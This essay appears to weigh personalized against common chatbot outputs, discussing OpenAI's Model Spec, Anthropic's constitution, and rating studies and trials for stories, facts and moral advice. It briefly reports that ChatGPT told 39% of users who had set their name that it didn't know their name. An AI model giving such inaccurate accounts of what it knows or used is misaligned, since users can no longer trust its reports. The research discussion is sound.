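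Information that belongs in a private answer may not belong in a message to someone else. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes the Spec's example of a woman who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant. If she later asks for help writing to her colleagues about changing a restaurant, the message should not reveal the pregnancy. To avoid this mistake, ChatGPT has to consider who will read the message, and knowing her tastes better would not help.

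One of the rules, a very demanding one, is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. Even a good system will sometimes get the personalization wrong, so a chatbot could also let people see the standard answer, at least for important questions.

Models should also answer fully and accurately when asked how they used personal information. Cornelißen suggests testing this by asking a model why it personalized an answer, but that test may be unreliable. In Wang's field study, ChatGPT told 39% of users who had entered their name in its settings that it didn't know their name. OpenAI's models have changed since then, but comparing answers with personalization on and off would still be a better test.

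Some limits depend on the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Several PRISM participants had also asked for age-appropriate behaviour. Age limits protect a group that may be more vulnerable, but the company has to know or guess a user's age to apply them, which again raises the problem of inferring personal traits.

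OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully behave as intended. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they offer little guidance in hard cases. The pregnancy example may be one of these. A harder case would be one where the user's colleagues needed to know about a health problem for their own safety.

### Claude's constitution and product settings

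Anthropic explains its aims for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. The two companies still divide control in similar ways. The January 2026 version of the constitution sets a few hard constraints that apply whatever anyone asks, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further if those companies allow it, for example by asking for crude language or harsh feedback.

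Anthropic says Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political topics and not volunteer its own opinions, but that this does not justify false balance where the evidence is clear.

Most people encounter these choices as product settings, which change often. In Wang's field study, ChatGPT users could turn memory on or off, delete individual memories, and write custom instructions about their work and the traits they wanted in the chatbot. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT also offered preset personalities, including professional, friendly and cynical ones, and Claude offered preset writing styles.

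A user who picks a preset, such as the professional personality, has stated a preference, so the system doesn't need to guess it from her age or past chats. But a preset applies to every topic, and someone may want brisk answers about spreadsheets and gentle ones about a bereavement.

Image generators can learn a user's taste more directly. Midjourney turned personalization on by default in version 7, released in April 2025, and had users rate about 200 images first, far more than the 15 that the PAMELA predictor used for each new user. So many ratings are practical for images because a user can judge each one in a second or two, while few people would read 200 pairs of chatbot replies to set up an account.

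### The companies' reasons

OpenAI makes defaults flexible mainly out of respect for users. In the February 2025 Spec, it wrote that it preferred to put as many rules as possible at the weakest level, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic". Defaults are still necessary because requests are often incomplete. For example, someone who asks for code may or may not want an explanation with it.

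The October 2026 version extends this reasoning to what users might want on reflection. A model can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that predicted regret as a decision the person has already made. OpenAI wants to avoid models that follow instructions too literally or seek immediate approval, as well as models that decide for themselves what people "really" want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds the political reason that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

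None of these reasons depends on how much people agree about a given kind of output. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, that they largely agreed with the Spec, and that it had changed some rules in response to their disagreements. But such a survey compares people's views with a company's rules, so it can't replace a beholder index.

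This may not matter much for settings that users actively choose. If nearly everyone likes the same tone, few people will change it, and the option does little harm. If tastes differ, those who care can pick another. The companies' argument from freedom works well for these settings without any measurement.

Users' freedom to change settings is a weaker justification for the defaults themselves, because it can't show that the defaults suit people who leave them alone. A user who never opens the settings gets whatever the company chose, so for that person the default is a consensus target. The same is true of whether memory is on from the start, and most of the ChatGPT users in Wang's study hadn't known that memory existed.

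## What study would settle the question for one kind of output?

A developer deciding how to train a story-writing chatbot would need two studies. A rating study would show how much readers' lasting tastes differ, and a randomized trial would show whether readers are better off when the chatbot follows those tastes.

Existing datasets on AI stories are too small for the rating study. In one of the datasets that Marco and colleagues combined, three experts judged each of 48 stories. In another, two people rated each of 65 stories.

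### The stories and the readers

Suppose the output is a story of about 400 words, written for a request such as "a ghost story set in a launderette". The study could use ten requests with four stories each and have 120 people read all 40 stories. This exceeds 60 raters and 30 items, after which adding more of either improves precision only a little.

The study needs several stories for each request. With only one, nobody could tell whether a reader disliked that story or dislikes ghost stories in general. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from a professional body for educational measurement, calls this "the problem of one". If a study includes only one example of something, such as one rater or one task, the effect of that example can't be separated from other effects, and the reliability figures are biased. Only differences within each set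 of four stories matter, because the developer has to choose between stories for the same request.

The stories should come from the models the developer would use, and researchers shouldn't remove weak stories or add broken ones, because the range of quality affects how much readers agree. Two of the four stories could be ordinary outputs, and the other two could come from instructions to vary the genre, tone or ending. Researchers could use the ordinary pair to measure how much readers disagree about what the chatbot writes now, and the varied pair to estimate how much more readers could gain from personalization.

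*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead had an AI model screen 100 pairs of answers for each participant and keep the 15 in which stored information about the person made the most difference. That is a sensible way to study the effects of memory, but it would exaggerate how often taste matters in ordinary use.

The same 120 people should also judge 40 factual answers and 40 pieces of moral advice. If different people judged each kind, a difference between stories and advice could just be a difference between the groups. If the answers average 100 words and the advice 150, each round, including the stories, has 26,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. With time for the ratings, two rounds might take each person five hours. At the $14 an hour that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid, paying the participants would cost about $8,400.

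### Two rounds of ratings and choices

Readers would rate from 1 to 7 how much they would like to receive each story. They wouldn't be asked how good it is, because they may answer that by guessing at other people's taste. After each set of four, they would pick the story they would most like to have received, or say that they have no preference. Researchers would use the ratings to estimate the variance components, and would also collect the choices because they are closer to the data that reward models learn from.

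Two weeks later, readers would judge everything again, with the stories in reverse order and their earlier answers hidden. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a similar delay and reversal, and included pairs of identical responses as an attention check. Annotators gave those pairs the highest similarity score in 31 of 32 cases. The story study could include a few identical pairs and exclude only people who repeatedly prefer one of two identical stories. Excluding everyone who changes their mind would hide the noise that the second round is meant to measure.

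A twist no longer surprises readers when they reread a story. If that bothers some readers more than others, those readers' tastes will look less stable than they are.

A personalized chatbot also has to choose stories that the user hasn't read. The researchers should therefore use each person's ratings for eight of the requests to predict their ratings for the other two. If someone reliably loves one story but nothing about it predicts what else they will like, the chatbot can't use that taste.

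### How many readers and requests are enough?

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, provides a two-step method for answering this question. A generalizability study estimates how much each source contributes to the total variation. A decision study uses those estimates to calculate how reliable a different design would be.

NCME's example is a writing test in which raters mark every student on every task. The reliability of the students' average scores is

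$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{student}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{student}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{student}\times\text{task}}}{n_{\text{task}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{student}\times\text{rater}}}{n_{\text{rater}}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{n_{\text{task}}\,n_{\text{rater}}}}$$

The same formula works for comparing AI models, with models in place of students, requests in place of tasks and readers in place of raters. In the example, the four variances are 0.25, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.12, in the order of the formula. With three tasks and two raters, G is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02), or 0.74. Other designs give these values:

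| | 1 rater | 2 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 3 tasks | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 10 tasks | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Adding tasks helps more than adding raters here, because students' results vary a lot from task to task while raters mostly agree about them. With one task, even an unlimited number of raters would raise G only to 0.63. The emoji ratings had the opposite problem. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated a G of just 0.336, and only adding raters could have raised it much.

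G also depends on how far the researchers want to generalize. In the writing example, G rises from 0.74 to 0.88 if the test will always use the same three tasks. A developer can't use the higher figure, because users will make requests that weren't in the study.

In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) had 10 experts and 106 students rate the creativity of 203 stories that other students had written in ten minutes. The two panels' average ratings were about equally reliable, at 0.924 and 0.925, but only because there were so many more students. Ten students would have reached 0.533. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.55 for a single expert's rating and about 0.10 for a single student's. A consensus target based on a handful of general readers would therefore depend heavily on which readers were chosen.

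These calculations treat individual taste as error, which is right for estimating an average but wrong for personalization. Suppose that within each set of stories, after adjusting for how generously each reader rates, shared taste makes up 15% of the variation, lasting individual taste 35% and noise 50%. The average of 120 readers would have a reliability of 0.95 after one round and 0.97 after two, so the second round would barely improve the consensus target. But averaging two rounds would halve the noise in each reader's ratings, raising the reliability of one reader's individual reaction to a story from 0.41 (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.50)) to 0.58 (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25)).

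### How readers' habits create false certainty

Suppose ten readers each compare stories by two AI models 100 times. That gives 1,000 votes, but if one reader always prefers the first model's style, that preference is counted 100 times. If readers' rates of choosing the first model typically vary by ten percentage points around 50%, the standard error of the overall result is about 3.5 points. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 points.

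In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with real ratings. One of their datasets contains 123 people's safety ratings of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They created many artificial datasets from it using two methods. The first kept each person's ratings together across conversations, which preserved that person's rating habits. The second drew raters separately for each conversation, so those habits did not carry over from one conversation to the next.

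They then compared two simulated AI models. One imitated the human ratings, and the other did the same but with 30% of its answers changed at random. For each comparison they calculated a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing such a large difference if the models were equally good.

With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, ignoring habits gave a p-value of 0.019, while keeping them gave 0.045. Ignoring habits made the difference look more certain on all eight measures they tried. When they changed only 20% of the worse model's answers, the difference in accuracy was significant with 25,000 ratings if they ignored habits, but not even with 50,000 if they kept them.

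Another dataset contained comments that raters had judged in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. These numbers don't apply directly to stories, because random changes only crudely approximate the differences between real models. The story study should still account for grouped ratings by calculating its uncertainty from resamples of whole readers and whole requests, never single ratings.

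Pandita and colleagues recommend having more people rate each item. They also point out that many public datasets leave out rater identifiers, which both this analysis and personalization need.

### Do people want others to get the same answer?

Someone can prefer one story without caring what other people read. To measure whether a participant who chose story A cares, researchers could say that another person made the same request and would prefer story B. They would then ask whether the other person should get A, B or either.

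Most people would probably say B or either for stories. For a question about a drug dose, they would presumably want everyone to get the correct answer. Their answers about moral advice are harder to predict and could be the most useful. If most people choose the advice they prefer even for someone who would prefer different advice, they are treating moral advice as a matter for a common standard rather than individual taste.

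The question's wording matters, as it does in surveys about moral objectivity, so the study should test at least two versions. Even a clear result would show only what people want.

### Do views converge?

Some participants could discuss a few of the items in groups of five and then vote again in private. Voting privately reduces the pressure to go along with the group while still disagreeing. Several groups should discuss the same items separately, to help show whether people changed their votes because of good reasons or deference. Other participants should judge the items a second time without discussion, in case thinking longer changes opinions by itself.

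Researchers can test the effect of expertise by adding a panel of trained readers. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the average ratings of the experts and the students correlated at 0.71. Correcting for noise in both averages raises this only to about 0.77, so the two groups had partly different ideas of creativity. Recruiting more students would not have removed this difference. In an earlier study of poems, the correlation was 0.22, so the developer would need to test poems separately.

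The result can also depend on which AI wrote the text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the two groups of readers disagreed about AI passages written from a prompt. Both groups preferred the AI passages after the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was imitating. Trained readers chose these passages for writing quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. The panels therefore need to judge new stories whenever the model changes substantially.

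For stories, expert agreement is a reason to offer users the experts' choice, for example as a "critics' pick" setting, but not to override a reader who likes something else.

### A trial with delayed outcomes

The rating study can't show what happens to people who use a personalized system for months. A trial could randomly assign new users to one of three versions for eight weeks:

- **Common:** the stories that a large panel liked best.
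- **Personalized:** stories chosen using the user's own ratings.
- **Mismatched:** stories chosen in the same way, but for a different user.

The mismatched version shows whether the process of personalizing stories simply improves them for everyone.

The developer should also decide in advance how strongly to personalize. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the instructions were to use stored information where relevant, people preferred the answers with access to it in 38.7% of comparisons and the answers without access in 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged as much personal context as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Testing only the stronger version might suggest that personalization fails, even though the real problem was overuse. People also gave their immediate preferences, which can't show whether they would come to value the personal answers later.

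After eight weeks, researchers could ask which stories people remember and whether they are glad they read them. Everyone would also rate a new set of unpersonalized stories. If the personalized group's tastes have become narrower or more extreme than the common group's, the system has probably changed them. The researchers should also check for a loss of variety by measuring how much the stories in each group differ from one another.

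Such a trial needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them. The effects of personalization on real people have been small, so a trial with 50 people per group would probably miss them. It makes sense to run the cheaper rating study first, and the trial only if the ratings suggest there is something to gain.

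### What changes for factual answers

For factual answers, researchers should first check accuracy against evidence. Participants would then rate correct answers that differ in length, technical level or layout. Because every answer would be correct, differences between participants' ratings would show whether to personalize the presentation and couldn't be mistaken for disagreement about the facts.

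A few answers should contain a plausible error. If participants rate these as highly as the correct ones, their ratings are not useful for training accuracy. Each question also needs enough detail, such as the country whose law applies, to have one correct answer for everyone. The delayed outcome is what participants know two weeks later, since they may not learn the most from the explanation they enjoy most.

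### What changes for moral advice

A person's rating of moral advice may reflect their values or just their side of the dispute. To tell these apart, researchers could give participants several disputes, such as a quarrel between two sisters over the care of their father. Some participants would rate the advice as the sister asking for it, others as the other sister, and others as an outsider. If ratings depend mainly on the role, the disagreement is about whose interests count, and personalization would favour whoever asks for advice. If people in the same role still disagree after two rounds of rating and a discussion, they more likely hold different values. Participants should see the disputes in random order, since order can affect moral judgments.

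In the trial, every version would have to meet the same limits on harm. Researchers should measure what users did, such as whether they apologized, as well as how they felt. They should also ask the other person in the conflict, if that person agrees to take part. That will miss many of the worst conflicts, because people who are afraid of each other are unlikely to both join a study. Evidence about those cases would have to come from counsellors or from reviews of the advice itself.

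### HUMAINE's planned repeat study

Prolific plans to have the same people judge the same HUMAINE comparisons twice, to find out why its predictors were right about only 66% of votes. In its report on votes up to June 2026, it said it had not yet run the study.

The share of repeated choices will give a range for how accurate the best possible predictor could be. If people choose the same model again 90% of the time, a perfect predictor would be right 90–95% of the time, so Prolific's predictors could be much more accurate. If the figure is 55%, a perfect predictor would be right only 55–66% of the time, and Prolific's predictors have little or no room to improve.

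A high figure wouldn't show whether the missing part is individual taste, because no two people judged the same conversations. Prolific could find out by also showing each pair of conversations to ten other people, although reading someone else's conversation is different from having it. The repeat study also wouldn't measure how the replies affected people afterwards.

Prolific is also asking past participants about their psychology, decision-making, taste and attitudes to AI. It set a modest target in advance, that the answers should predict people's judgments better than demographics do. Demographics have an association of about 0.1 with those judgments. Prolific doesn't expect the answers to help much in predicting which model someone prefers, so reaching the target would provide little evidence about whether to personalize replies.

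### A decision procedure

The developer should publish the thresholds before collecting data, so that nobody can adjust them to fit a preferred answer. The thresholds for stories could be as follows.

1. **Set the common limits.** Anything that evidence can settle, or that could seriously harm someone else, gets a common standard whatever the ratings show. The remaining steps apply to what is left.
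2. **Check that preferences last.** If the ratings within each set have a test-retest correlation below 0.2, use a consensus target. Even a system that knew everyone's lasting opinions perfectly would predict only about 65% of choices between two stories.
3. **Estimate the gain.** Use the variance components and the predictions for new requests to calculate how much better a personalized choice would be than the common one. If the 95% interval is entirely below 10%, use a consensus target. If it includes 10%, collect more data. If it is entirely above 10%, run the trial.
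4. **Compare the three versions.** Personalization has to beat both the common and the mismatched stories. If the mismatched stories do just as well as the personalized ones and beat the common ones, use them to improve the common standard.
5. **Check the delayed outcomes.** If the trial can rule out a loss of more than a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the common version, personalize. If the harm comes from something the developer can limit, such as a shrinking range of genres, use bounded personalization. Otherwise, keep the consensus target.

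The beholder index needed to meet the 10% threshold in step 3 depends on how well the system learns individual taste. The index has to be at least 0.46 if the system's estimates correlate at 0.5 with people's individual tastes, and at least 0.77 if they correlate at only 0.25. With the invented figures above (15% shared and 35% individual), the index is 0.70. The expected gain is then 26% with the better estimates and 7% with the weaker ones, so for these readers only the system with the better estimates would justify a trial.

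For factual answers, step 1 determines the content, and the other steps apply only to presentation. Moral advice needs an extra check before step 3. If separate groups reach the same view after discussion, regardless of which side people were assigned, the developer should use that view as the common standard. If they still disagree and most people want everyone to get the same advice, the chatbot should present the main views fairly. If they disagree but don't mind others getting different advice, the developer can continue to step 3, with protection for the other person already in place.

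### Where measurement ends

No experiment can show that 10% is the right threshold, because the choice depends on how the developer weighs a better story against the drawbacks of collecting personal data. A user who values privacy might demand a much larger gain.

An average improvement can also leave some readers worse off. Suppose personalization makes stories 0.3 points better for 70% of readers and 0.4 points worse for the other 30%. The average gain is 0.09 points, but someone has to decide whether it is fair to the minority. The developer could avoid part of this conflict by letting readers switch personalization off, provided that those it hurts realize their stories are worse.

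Choosing the outcomes involves values too. If a reader finishes more stories but stops trying new genres, the trial can measure both changes but not whether her reading life has improved. In the sisters' quarrel, the study can show that one kind of advice leaves the user happier and her sister worse off. The developer has to make a moral judgment about how much the sister's interests should count before choosing what to train the chatbot to do.
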